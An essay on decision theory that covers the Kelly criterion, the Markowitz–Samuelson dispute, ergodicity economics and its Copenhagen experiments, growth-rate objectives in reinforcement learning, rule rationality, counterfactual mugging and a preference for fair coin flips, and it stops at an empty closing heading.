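Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, recommended in the 1950s that investors who reinvest everything maximize their expected log return, and he defended this advice again in *Investment for the Long Run* (1976). In a later book, he illustrated his argument with two investors, Harry and Paul, in a passage that RiversHedge quotes. If Harry's portfolio has a higher expected log return than Paul's, then with probability one Harry will eventually become richer than Paul and stay richer forever.

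This theorem and Samuelson's are compatible. How long Harry needs to take the lead for good depends on how the bets turn out and has no upper limit. On any date fixed in advance, Paul may still be ahead, and an investor who retires on that date cares how far ahead or behind he is.

Markowitz acknowledged that an investor with a finite life need not choose Harry's portfolio. In a passage that Ziemba reproduces, he said the disagreement depends on what one holds fixed as the game gets longer. If the utility function for final wealth stays the same, Samuelson is right, and the log rule does not even approach the best expected utility. But if the utility function for the growth rate stays the same, the log rule is best in the limit.

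Suppose an investor values the average growth factor per toss, (Wₙ/W₀)^(1/n). For a game of n tosses, this is a power utility of final wealth with γ = 1/n. With two tosses, the investor has Tom's utility and stakes half their wealth. The best stake falls to 27.9% with ten tosses and 25.3% with a hundred. As the game gets longer, the investor's outcome utility gets closer to a logarithm, so their stake approaches the Kelly stake.

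For any given number of bets, this is a legitimate policy value, because it is the expected value of a function of the outcome and so satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It would suit a fund manager whose bonus depends on annualised returns. It is a strange value for someone who plans to spend the money, because two people who retire on the same day with the same needs would value the same sums differently if one had made more bets. In 1971, Samuelson had already called the goal of maximising the expected average compound return arbitrary.

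In a game that never ends, Markowitz's ranking, "eventually ahead forever", has a different problem because it leaves some policies unranked. For example, the lead keeps switching between staking half and never betting, so the ranking violates completeness. Scoring each policy by its long-run growth rate fixes this by giving both a score of zero. But the growth rate doesn't depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time, so an investor who loses 99% of their wealth and then adopts the Kelly rule scores as well as one who followed it from the start.

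Such a score is consistent, and *Optimal Portfolio Decision Making Where the Horizon is Infinite* shows that maximising the expected logarithm each period is optimal for any investor whose utility depends only on the tail of the sequence of wealth. That utility doesn't depend on how much the investor owns on any particular date, or even over their whole lifetime. Ziemba, who defends the Kelly rule in practice, accepts that this theory has little to do with most uses of the rule.

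Levy (2025), in *The maximum geometric mean criterion*, concludes that neither Markowitz's claim nor Samuelson's is fully correct over an infinite horizon, but that Markowitz is right in practice for portfolios of stocks and bonds. For relative risk aversion below 1.7, the growth-maximising portfolio is the same as the investor's own best portfolio, presumably because both hold only stocks. For higher risk aversion, the growth-maximising portfolio is better over horizons of 12 to 15 years or more, by a test that counts only preferences Levy regards as economically relevant. A power-utility investor by definition prefers their own best portfolio, so this second result depends on excluding some preferences, which Samuelson would presumably have disputed.

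### Is it "just" logarithmic utility?

The dispute resumed in 2021 on the forum LessWrong. The user SimonM argued in *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* that the rule is useful because people can repeat and compound their bets, which makes taking logarithms natural. Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that nearly every good argument for the rule assumes logarithmic utility somewhere, and that most arguments without that assumption are bad.

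Demski mainly criticized the argument from typical outcomes. The derivation of the Kelly rule treats 100 tosses as if exactly 50 will land heads. A gambler who starts with $100 and always stakes half their money would then break even. But with 51 heads they finish with $400, and with 49 they finish with $25. Each of these outcomes is almost as likely as an even split, and the two average $212.50. Over many tosses, the share of heads converges to one half, but the gap between the number of heads and an even split does not converge to zero, and each extra head multiplies wealth.

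John Wentworth, whom Demski quotes, made the more general claim that maximising the median, or any other fixed quantile, leads to the Kelly rule. That is true only as the number of tosses grows without bound. For 100 tosses, the fixed stake with the highest median is 25%, the Kelly stake. The 2% quantile (the level that wealth falls below in about one run in fifty) corresponds to 40 heads, and the stake that maximises it is 10%. For the 98% quantile, the stake is 40%. Even with 10,000 tosses, the stake that maximises the 2% quantile is 23.5%.

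Demski also thinks quantiles are a poor basis for decisions in general. An agent who maximises the median doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Maximising the 2% quantile avoids this, but if a task carries an unavoidable 10% chance of total failure, all options look equally bad.

SimonM's claim of "competitive optimality", that no other strategy can beat the Kelly rule more than half of the time, is false as stated. Demski accepted this argument as neither mistaken nor dependent on logarithmic utility, and it would appeal to people who want to be richer than their neighbours. However, a rival can stake slightly more than a quarter on the first toss, increase the excess after each tails by enough that the next heads puts it ahead, and then copy the Kelly bettor. Over ten tosses, this rival finishes ahead in 1,023 runs out of 1,024, by perhaps a twentieth of a percent. In the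 remaining run, it ends with about half the Kelly bettor's wealth.

A rival is unlikely to finish far ahead of the Kelly bettor. With the tripling coin, the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of 1, however the rival bets. So the chance that the rival finishes with at least twice the Kelly bettor's wealth is at most one half, and the chance of at least ten times as much is at most one tenth. This gives a person who wants to avoid falling far behind a reason to use the Kelly rule that doesn't depend on having logarithmic utility.

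SimonM admitted they had no real sense of their own utility function, but wanted to act in ways they could repeat without risking ruin. Demski agreed, and inferred that our preferences must be closer to a logarithm than to a straight line, because the Kelly rule looks sane and staking everything looks mad. This argument supports caution more than it supports the Kelly rule. With the tripling coin, any stake below 100% avoids reaching zero and any stake below 50% makes wealth grow in the long run, so Harriet's 12.1% does both, as the Kelly stake does.

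Demski is right about advice to someone who cares only about their wealth on a fixed date. If that person should follow the Kelly rule in every such game, their utility must be logarithmic. But Kelly and Thorp were advising people who wanted the highest long-run growth, and in that case the logarithm follows from the goal and from the way the bets compound.

### What a logarithmic bettor reveals

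Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth on the tripling coin therefore doesn't necessarily have logarithmic utility. Suppose someone with $100 must keep $50 for rent, and their utility is the square root of the rest. They stake half of the spare $50, which is a quarter of the total. A second bet would reveal the difference. After a win they have $150 and stake $50, or a third, while a logarithmic bettor stakes $37.50.

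If a bettor maximises the expected utility of wealth, observing more of their choices helps identify their utility function. Thorp reports a theorem that any two smooth, risk-averse utility functions that represent different preferences recommend different portfolios in some one-period choice. Enough choices would therefore distinguish logarithmic utility from the alternatives. But a person who wants the highest long-run growth and a person with logarithmic utility make the same choices whenever winnings compound, so observing more bets of that kind will never show which aim a bettor has.

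Suppose the weekly allowance in Kelly's example is raised to $1,000, and in the last week the gambler has another $1,000 in savings. Someone with logarithmic utility would stake a quarter of the total, or $500. Kelly's gambler stakes the whole $1,000 allowance, because his winnings add up instead of compounding. An observer who took the quantity he maximizes in each situation for his utility function would conclude that he valued money logarithmically while he could reinvest his winnings and linearly once he could not.

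*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a post from March 2026, considers a single bet in which a rich eccentric will accept any stake on a game that the reader has a ¾ chance of winning at even money. The post suggests that the stake most people first choose is far too low, and appeals to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But the theorem doesn't determine the stake. Harriet would bet 27% of her wealth, Dick 50%, Tom 80% and Victor everything, and all four satisfy the axioms. Long-run growth doesn't determine the stake either, because the offer comes only once.

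The amounts people actually bet may not reveal a utility or a goal. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Lynn describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people with financial or quantitative training. For half an hour, they could bet at even money on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time, and they could win up to $250. If they had all bet 20% of their current balance each time, as the Kelly rule advises, about 95% should have reached the limit. Only 21% reached it, and 28% lost everything.

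## When measured utility changes with the way wealth grows

Kelly's gambler seemed to value money logarithmically when he could reinvest his winnings and linearly when he could not. Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory and his colleagues have built a research programme called ergodicity economics on this pattern. They model people as wanting their wealth to grow as fast as possible over time. If they are right, the utility function an economist infers from someone's choices mostly reflects how that person's wealth grows and only partly their taste for risk.

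The name comes from physics. Here, a quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel copies of a process equals its average over time in a single copy.

### One coin, repeated in two ways

The programme's standard example comes from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014). A fair coin adds 50% to a gambler's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. A gambler with $100 ends one toss with $150 or $60, an average of $105.

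There are two ways to repeat this gamble. The gambler could win $50 or lose $40 on every toss, so that the changes add up. Or the percentages could apply to whatever the gambler has at the time, so that the changes multiply. One head and one tail then multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 tosses, the results are very different:

| Starting with $100 | Changes of $50 or −$40 | Changes of 50% or −40% |
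|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | $600 | $13,150 |
| Median wealth | $600 | $0.52 |
| Chance of being ahead | 86% | 14% |

When the changes multiply, average wealth is about 131 times the starting amount and median wealth about 0.005 times. More than half of the average comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 60,000 tries. After 1,000 tosses, only about one gambler in 7,000 is ahead, though average wealth still grows by 5% per toss.

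Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that evaluating a gamble requires knowing how it repeats. They set aside one-off gambles because almost any gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. For example, someone who loses their house cannot bet it again. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, likewise holds that the question of whether to accept a single toss has no definite answer until the later decisions are specified.

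Later choices matter in expected-utility theory too, since they determine the derived utility of $150 and $60. But the theory also requires the agent's preferences between final outcomes. Peters and Gell-Mann think they can do without these preferences, and write that they "have no need for the concept of utility".

### The ergodicity transformation

Their replacement for utility is a function that Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call the ergodicity transformation. It is an increasing function v of wealth, chosen so that the change in v each round has the same distribution whatever the current wealth is, and is independent of earlier changes. Over T rounds, the total change in v is then a sum of T independent draws from one distribution. By the law of large numbers,

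[v(x_T) − v(x₀)]/T → E[v(x₁) − v(x₀)],

where x_t is wealth after t rounds. The left side is the average growth that one gambler experiences over time, and the right side is an expected value for a single round. Someone who wants the fastest long-run growth can therefore choose the gamble with the highest expected change in v, exactly as if v were their utility function.

If each round adds a random amount D to wealth, the change in wealth is D however much the gambler has, so v(x) = x works. The coin's expected change is then +$5, and the gambler should accept the bet. If each round instead multiplies wealth by a random factor R, the change in wealth is x(R − 1), which depends on x. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ln R for any x, so v(x) = ln x works. The expected change in v is then ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053, a loss of about 5.1% per toss, and the gambler should refuse.

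Other wealth processes have other transformations. In the continuous processes that Peters and Adamou study, the slope of v is inversely proportional to the size of the random swings at each level of wealth. If the swings grow in proportion to the square root of wealth, v is the square root of wealth, √x. For example, suppose √x rises by 3 or falls by 2 each round. Someone with $100 moves to $169 or $64, and someone with $10,000 moves to $10,609 or $9,604. The second person has a hundred times as much money, but the gap between their outcomes is only about ten times as wide.

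Not every wealth process has an ergodicity transformation. In the other direction, Peters and Adamou state that any utility function with a smooth enough inverse has a matching wealth process, for which maximising expected utility also maximises long-run growth. This is too general, because utility with an upper limit cannot rise at a steady rate forever. For example, if Harriet's utility, −1/w, started at −1 and rose by 0.1 each round, it would reach zero after ten rounds, which would require infinite wealth.

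The result still applies to many functions, including the linear and logarithmic ones. So, as with Kelly's gambler, a researcher has to change how wealth grows and measure again to distinguish a wish for growth from a utility for money.

### Which utility do they fail to maximise?

Peters and Adamou summarise their criticism as "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", which uses "utility" in two senses. An expected-utility maximiser ranks lotteries by the expected value of an outcome utility u. The utility that such people supposedly fail to maximise is u(x_t), the utility of the wealth one gambler actually ends up with after t rounds. Since u rises with wealth, having more of this utility just means having more money.

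Victor, whose utility is linear, accepts the multiplying coin every time. This policy maximises his expected utility at any date fixed in advance, but no policy guarantees him the highest realised utility. After 100 tosses, accepting has turned out better than refusing if at least 56 were heads, and worse otherwise. The probability that refusing turns out better approaches one as the number of tosses grows. The criticism is correct on this point, and Samuelson accepted the same point about the Kelly rule.

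Peters and Adamou go further and say that an expected-utility maximiser "is guaranteed (with probability one) to lose actual utility over time" unless u is the ergodicity transformation. This is false at any finite date, even for Victor, who is ahead in 14% of runs after 100 tosses. As the number of tosses grows without bound, it is true of Victor but not of most expected-utility maximisers. An investor with a power utility accepts this bet only if their relative risk aversion is below about 0.49. Tom's is 0.5, so he narrowly refuses, and Dick and Harriet refuse too.

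If the investors can stake part of their wealth, Dick stakes a quarter of his, and it grows at 0.62% per toss. Harriet stakes about 12.5% of hers, and it grows at 0.47%. Her utility function is not the ergodicity transformation, yet her wealth and her realised utility both rise in the long run with probability one. Her wealth falls behind Dick's, but by her own preferences his extra growth isn't worth the risk.

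Peters also objects that an individual never receives an expected value, because it averages over possible worlds and only one of them will be real. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that expected-utility theory doesn't require anyone to receive it, since the theory applies even to one-off decisions. The growth theory does need ergodicity, because it replaces an average over time with an expected value.

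Peters and Adamou offer long-run growth as an alternative foundation for expected utility, based on how wealth changes over time rather than on psychology. But wanting the fastest growth is itself a preference, and Harriet doesn't have it. A commenter in the forum discussion *meetup notes ole peters on ergodicity* suspects that the argument is circular, since maximising expected growth amounts to maximising log wealth, but thinks Peters has still identified something real.

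### Short games and money to spend

Doctor and colleagues give an example in which the growth rate is a terrible guide. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 0.9999 each round, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. B leaves $10 million with a probability above 0.999. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because the exponent of wealth, written as a power of 10, falls by 3 per round under A and by an average of about 19 under B.

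The example doesn't refute the claim about the long run, because B's disaster becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 rounds, and B almost certainly ends up far behind A in a long enough series. But the example does show that nobody should choose by growth rate over three rounds merely because wealth multiplies. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would also choose A, so the example counts equally against giving everyone that utility function.

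Under Peters and Adamou's criterion, one process is better than another if the probability that it is ahead approaches one over time, however long that takes. By this criterion, a bank account that starts with $1 and pays 1% a year is better than an income of $50,000 a year saved without interest, although the account takes about 1,840 years to get ahead.

Most people also want to spend some of their money before the end. Doctor and colleagues point out that people try to avoid large temporary falls in income and spend more while raising children, so the growth of their wealth doesn't measure how well they are doing. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, challenges growth maximisation with the example of an investor who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, receives an income in each period, and must decide how much to spend and how much to put into a risky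 asset. Given a utility function and the relevant probabilities, a competent doctoral student could compute the best plan, but Toda doubts that growth maximisation can provide any answer.

The difficulty is easy to see in a case without risk. Suppose a retired person has $300,000, earns no interest and has three periods left to live. Spending $100,000 in each period is sensible, though it reduces wealth to zero. A person who cared only about the growth of wealth would spend nothing.

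Toda also compares the two theories on a simpler problem, in which an investor divides wealth between a stock and a safe asset and cares only about final wealth. An investor who maximises growth puts a share (μ − r)/σ² into the stock, where μ is the stock's expected return, r is the safe return and σ is the stock's volatility. An investor who maximises expected utility with constant relative risk aversion puts in that share divided by their risk aversion. If the stock's expected return is 5 percentage points above the safe return and its volatility is 20%, the growth maximiser borrows to put 125% of their wealth into the stock, while an expected utility maximiser with a relative risk aversion of 3 puts in 42%.

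Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions. The label is too harsh, since Toda accepts that this portfolio formula is testable. Peters and Adamou add a broader prediction, that a change in how wealth grows should change the utility function a person appears to have. They answer complaints about scope by saying that the theory now covers more than additive and multiplicative processes, and that related work applies it to discounting. But their model still contains only wealth, so the problem Toda raised about spending remains.

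### Two experiments with additive and multiplicative wealth

Two experiments in Copenhagen tested whether apparent utility changes in this way. Both estimated each participant's relative risk aversion, η, by fitting a power utility function, for which η is 0 if utility is linear and 1 if it is logarithmic. Growth maximisers should therefore have an η of 0 when changes in wealth add up and 1 when they multiply. The rival hypothesis was that each person has the same η in both conditions.

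In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues gave participants 1,000 kroner (about $155) on each of two days. The participants first watched nine abstract images change their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, though nobody told the participants that the days differed. They then chose repeatedly between two pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had an even chance of being the one that counted.

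In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more people and changed several features that critics had questioned. They registered their design and analysis in advance.

| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
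| Results of choices | Hidden | Shown after each choice |
| Gambles that affected wealth | 10, picked at random | All |
| Limits on pay | 0 to 2,000 kroner a day | 0 to 5,000 kroner |
| η when changes add up | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| η when changes multiply | 1.15 | 1.06 |

In both experiments, the estimates are close to 0 in the additive condition and close to 1 in the multiplicative one. In Skjold and colleagues' data, the group's 95% intervals run from −0.08 to 0.27 and from 0.66 to 1.46, respectively. All 58 participants had a higher estimate in the multiplicative condition. The statistical model contributes to this agreement, because it pulls each person's estimate towards the group's. People who were more cautious than others in one condition also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

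The raw choices in the earlier experiment are weaker evidence for linear utility in the additive condition. In 25 of the 312 trials, a person with linear utility would have chosen differently from a person with logarithmic utility. In those trials, participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time when changes multiplied and 49% of the time when they added up. Their choices shifted in the predicted direction, but they showed no preference for the linear option in the additive condition.

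Measuring η this way works only when the gambles are large compared with wealth. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, simulated agents with different utility functions and found that they made the same choices once they became rich enough. Skjold and colleagues therefore intervened when a participant's wealth became too high or too low for the choices to be informative.

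*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports a third experiment, in which 81 respondents chose between pairs of bets with printed numbers. The bets in each pair had equal averages but different spreads. Respondents under time pressure chose the safer bet more often than the others did when changes in wealth multiplied, but not when they added up. This result is hard to interpret because only the six respondents who ended with the most money won a prize, so even a cautious person could sensibly take risks to reach the top six.

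### Did the participants' utility change?

The shift could mean that participants valued money linearly in one session and logarithmically in the other. It could also mean that each participant had one fixed outcome utility for the final payment, and that the two sessions gave points different derived utilities. The underlying problem, which Doctor and colleagues raised about the first experiment, is that the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one, although participants received nothing until the end.

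Suppose a participant in Skjold and colleagues' experiment has logarithmic utility for final wealth. When gambles multiply wealth, derived utility is also logarithmic, so η is 1. When gambles add to or subtract from wealth, the participant can expect to gain more points later. Someone who always chose the gamble with the higher average would gain, on average, about 31 points a round, or 5,000 over the session, if the experimenters never intervened. If that gain were certain, the derived utility of x points at the start would be ln(x + 5,000). Relative risk aversion would be x/(x + 5,000), which is 0.17 at the starting wealth of 1,000. The same utility for final wealth can therefore produce roughly the reported pattern.

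If this explanation is right, η should rise towards 1 as the additive session goes on and fewer gains remain. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift between conditions in both the first and second halves of the choices, which counts against the explanation. It also fits the earlier experiment poorly. Only ten gambles counted there, so even a perfect chooser could expect only about 500 kroner from the other nine, which would lower η to about 0.67, not to 0.15.

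The limits on pay suggest a different explanation for the earlier experiment. Suppose a participant values kroner linearly, starts with 1,000 and knows that any amount above 2,000 is lost. When changes multiply, a few good results can carry wealth far past the limit, so further gains are often wasted while losses can still reduce the payout. When changes add up, wealth reaches the floor at zero and the ceiling at 2,000 more equally often, so the effects of the two limits partly cancel.

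If we treat the other nine gambles as bell-shaped noise, the derived utility of 1,000 kroner has a relative risk aversion of 1.0 to 1.4 in the multiplicative session and 0 to 0.4 in the additive one, depending on how well the participant chooses in those nine gambles. Meder and colleagues' estimates of 1.15 and 0.15 each fall within the corresponding range. So someone who wanted the largest average payment could look like a person whose utility had changed from linear to logarithmic. But participants would have to have known or guessed the limit, and the instructions that Meder and colleagues quote do not mention it.

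The later experiment also had a maximum payment. Without intervention, a growth-maximising participant would typically have multiplied their wealth by about 6,000 in the multiplicative session, so the limits and interventions must have affected what many choices were worth. A full test would have to include them when calculating derived utility.

Doctor and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require either kind of utility to change. Multiplicative changes are harder to work out, and people tend to avoid gambles whose probabilities or results they find unclear. Skjold and colleagues checked how well participants had learned the images and found no systematic difference between the conditions. But participants only had to say which of two images was better, not how much better, which they needed to know to evaluate the gambles.

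A clearer test would give participants 1,000 points in each session and offer them one final toss, announced as the last. The toss would be for +500 or −400 points in the additive session and for +50% or −40% in the multiplicative one. Both gambles lead to 1,500 or 600 points. With the same payment rule in both sessions, anyone with a fixed outcome utility for the payment should make the same choice twice. A participant who had learned to follow the growth rate in each session would accept the additive gamble and refuse the multiplicative one. Neither Copenhagen experiment reports such a comparison.

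Even that test would not separate a utility function that changes from a fixed desire for growth, because both descriptions predict the same choices. Meder and colleagues prefer the second description and see the shift as "a stable preference for growing wealth over time" in different circumstances. But a person who accepts the first offer and refuses the second has no single outcome utility for money alone, because the same final amounts would justify a risk in one session but not in the other.

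### Time averages in reinforcement learning

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a standard learning algorithm that could choose its stake on the multiplying coin and still learned policies that lost money. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, train a program on a weighted mixture of the expected return and an estimate of the growth rate. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) argues that the time-average view suits machines in particular, since they have no psychology for a utility function to refer to. The designers of these machines still have to decide whether they want growth.

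Some of the examples don't need time averages. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns about 89 points per trip on a direct route and 80 on a safe one, but has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each direct trip. The direct route is better for a single trip, but over 23 or more trips the safe route has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing afterwards. Always choosing the direct route is a mistake because it maximizes the expected score of a single trip, when the designer cares about the whole series.

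## When the best policy includes acts that are not best

Early in a long series of trips, taking the safe route is part of the delivery robot's best policy, and it is also the robot's best act once the later trips are counted. But some policies that are best as a whole require an act that leaves the agent worse off, even when all of the act's consequences are counted.

### Umbrellas in the desert

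Aumann (2008), in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, distinguishes two ways of being rational. An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational person follows a rule that does well on average over many similar situations, even in the odd case where it does badly. Aumann introduces the distinction with the economist Reinhard Selten, who carried an umbrella in all weathers, even in the Negev desert in summer. Selten lived in Germany, where sunshine can quickly turn to rain, and he couldn't be bothered to change his rule for a trip to Israel. Aumann fastens his seat belt to drive around the block at 10 km/h for the same reason.

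In these two cases the rule saves thought, so following it may also be the best act if we count the nuisance of deciding. The ultimatum game is a harder case. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide 100 German marks with a stranger, the responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The players never meet and play only once, so a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. In the experiments, most proposers offered 35 marks or more and responders accepted, but some proposers offered only 20 and were refused.

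Aumann argues that people follow a rule against letting others push them around, and that pride and anger enforce it. The rule usually benefits them because other people hear about it when someone accepts a bad deal. In the experiment nobody else finds out, but people get angry anyway. Aumann compares this with an experiment in which the entomologist Andreas Bertsch fed bees only from blue artificial flowers for the first weeks of their lives and then moved the nectar to yellow ones. The bees kept returning to the blue flowers until they starved, although their rule would have served them well in a real meadow.

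Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten low offers come from people who will remember the answer, and that accepting 20 marks from them leads to bad treatment that costs 50 marks later. The tenth offer is anonymous. Accepting every low offer averages 20 − 0.9 × 50 = −25 marks, refusing every one averages 0, and accepting only the anonymous ones averages 0.1 × 20 = 2. The best policy is therefore to accept only the anonymous offers. Refusing every offer, which includes the mistake of turning down the anonymous ones, is best only if the person cannot tell the cases apart or if doing so costs more than 2 marks per offer.

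This may be why Aumann recommends the distinction only as a description of behaviour. He says he would advise the student to "take the 20 DM", though he might not manage it himself. *Naturalized Rationality, Evolutionary Psychology and Economic Theory* (2013) argues that even as a description, rule-rationality is a call for evolutionary explanations rather than a new paradigm for economics.

### Rules that other people can see

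A rule can also benefit an agent because of how other people respond to it, and then a cleverer agent has no reason to give it up. Heller and Winter's *Rule Rationality* (2015) models this with two players who will face one randomly chosen game out of several. Each player first sorts the games into groups, and must act the same way in every game within a group. Each then sees how the other sorted the games, learns which of their own groups contains the actual game, and picks an act.

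Their first example has two equally likely games. In both, each player earns 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone earns 0. The games differ only in the payoff for defecting alone, which is 9.5 in the first (a Prisoner's Dilemma) and 8.5 in the second (a Stag Hunt). Players who treat the games separately will both defect in the first, since defecting is better whatever the other does. Even if they both cooperate in the second, they average only (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

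Players who treat the games as the same can cooperate in both and earn 9. Neither gains by defecting, which would also average (9.5 + 8.5)/2 = 9. Neither gains by openly choosing to tell the games apart, because the other would then defect in both. Yet whenever the first game comes up, each player gives up the half point they could gain by defecting.

The result depends on the players seeing each other's rules. Someone who could secretly tell the games apart would defect in the first and cooperate in the second, averaging 9.25. Heller and Winter report that if rules are completely unobservable, every equilibrium is act-rational. They suggest that people often reveal their rules, for example when a shop refuses a late return because "it is against our policy".

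In another of their examples, one player does better by visibly refusing to learn which game it is. If the player knew, there would always be a tempting selfish act, so the other player would play safe and both would earn 1. If the player doesn't know, cooperating is the player's best act, the other player cooperates too, and both earn 9. An expected-utility maximiser facing only chance never loses by learning sooner, but this isn't guaranteed in games, where other people react to what the agent knows.

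Heller and Winter also propose an explanation for why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. Suppose that half of all bargaining ends after one offer, while in the other half the responder can refuse and make a final counteroffer that would win the whole sum. A responder who treats both kinds alike expects to get half the sum by refusing, and so turns down anything less. When the bargaining has only one round, refusing costs the responder money.

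### Paying after the coin has landed

In these games the rule helps by influencing what others do next. Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) removes every later benefit. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You have never heard of this game and will never meet Omega again.

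| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, but after tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. The usual proof that the best policy consists of best acts assumes that changing the act in one branch doesn't change the payoffs in the others. It fails here because the payoff after heads depends on what you would do after tails.

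The case for paying begins with a commitment that nearly everyone would make given advance notice. You could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused, and you would be glad you had. Nesov asks why you should need the contract. One commenter adds that if the coin had landed heads and Omega had told you that you missed $10,000 because you are someone who refuses, you would have wished to be someone who pays, but being that person means paying when the coin lands tails.

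*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) similarly concludes, from an agent designer's perspective, that a decision theory should choose among whole policies and then act on the best one. Suppose a blackmailer targets only those it expects to pay, and so leaves a known refuser alone. Causal decision theory, which scores each act by what it causes, recommends paying once the threat arrives, but it also recommends building agents that refuse.

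The case for refusing is that the coin has already landed, so you know you are in the branch where the money is lost and nothing you do now can bring you the prize. Nesov also rules out a copy of you collecting it in some parallel world. A disposition can be useful even if some of the acts it produces are not sensible. On this view, the contract would be worth signing because it would give you a reason to pay later that you otherwise lack.

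Another commenter imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the paying policy is worth 4,950(1 − p) and the refusing policy 10,000p, so paying is better only when p is below about 33%. Nesov's defenders reply that Omega is part of the problem as stated, and that No-mega is far less likely. But someone who judges policies by what they knew beforehand can dismiss No-mega only if they thought No-mega unlikely from the start, not merely because Omega has turned up.

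The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about which probabilities to use. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that scoring whole policies is not enough to make an agent pay. If you set the probability of tails to 1 because you have seen it, the policy of paying is worth −$100. It is worth $4,950 only if you keep using the probabilities from before the toss, which decision theorists call being updateless.

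A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the same structure without a supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at guessing how Alice thinks, states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she always hides her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents each time. When the card is low, she would lose nothing by showing it. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 on each high card and an average of 50 cents per game. Politicians who deny every false rumour face the same problem, because failing to deny a rumour then suggests that it is true.

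*Embedded Agency* also notes that this approach works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Alice can work out her policy before the deal, but a real person whom Omega asks for $100 has to invent the earlier point of view after the fact, and there may be no definite answer to how likely Omega and No-mega seemed then.

### The mother who flips a coin

Paying Omega doesn't require unusual preferences. Someone who wants only money can still choose to pay, because the policy of paying has the higher expected payoff. In other cases, the policy itself is valuable in a way that its outcomes are not. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with one treat that she cannot divide between her two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than give it to either one outright.

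The mother's preference for the coin flip violates the independence axiom. If giving the treat to her daughter is as good as giving it to her son, then replacing the son with the daughter in half of the cases should make no difference, so the flip should be no better than choosing outright. Her case also differs from that of the person who signed a lease before learning their salary. A hidden choice like that can only make a mixture worse than the average of its parts, but she finds the mixture better.

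Suppose she scores a procedure by V = 10 + 4q(1 − q), where q is the daughter's overall chance of getting the treat. Then her policies have these values:

| Procedure | Daughter's chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to either child outright | 1 or 0 | 10 |
| Flip once and accept the result | ½ | 11 |
| Flip, and flip once more if the daughter wins | ¼ | 10.75 |
| Keep flipping until the son wins | 0 | 10 |

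Now suppose she flips and the daughter wins. The son points out that his mother prefers flipping to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another flip. If she ignored the past, she would compare 10 with 11 and agree. She would agree again after the next flip, and if each flip cost a cent, she would keep paying and never hand over the treat.

The table shows why she should refuse. A second flip for the loser's benefit lowers his sister's overall chance to a quarter, which is less fair than the original flip. Bradley and Stefánsson give this answer in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* for an older version of the case, which the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. They add that the winner may also have gained a right to the prize.

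Expected utility can accommodate the mother's preference for the coin flip if the outcomes include how the child came to get the treat. "The daughter gets it after one fair flip" and "the son gets it after one fair flip" would each have a utility of 11, while either child getting it outright would have a utility of 10. The flip then has an expected utility of 11, and the mother satisfies the independence axiom. There is a reason to redescribe the outcomes this way, because a child who never had a chance has a complaint that a child who lost the toss does not. Without any limit on redescription, the theory could fit any behaviour. Including this history also means that u depends on chances that have already passed, as well as on who gets the treat.

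### Hammond's argument from decision trees

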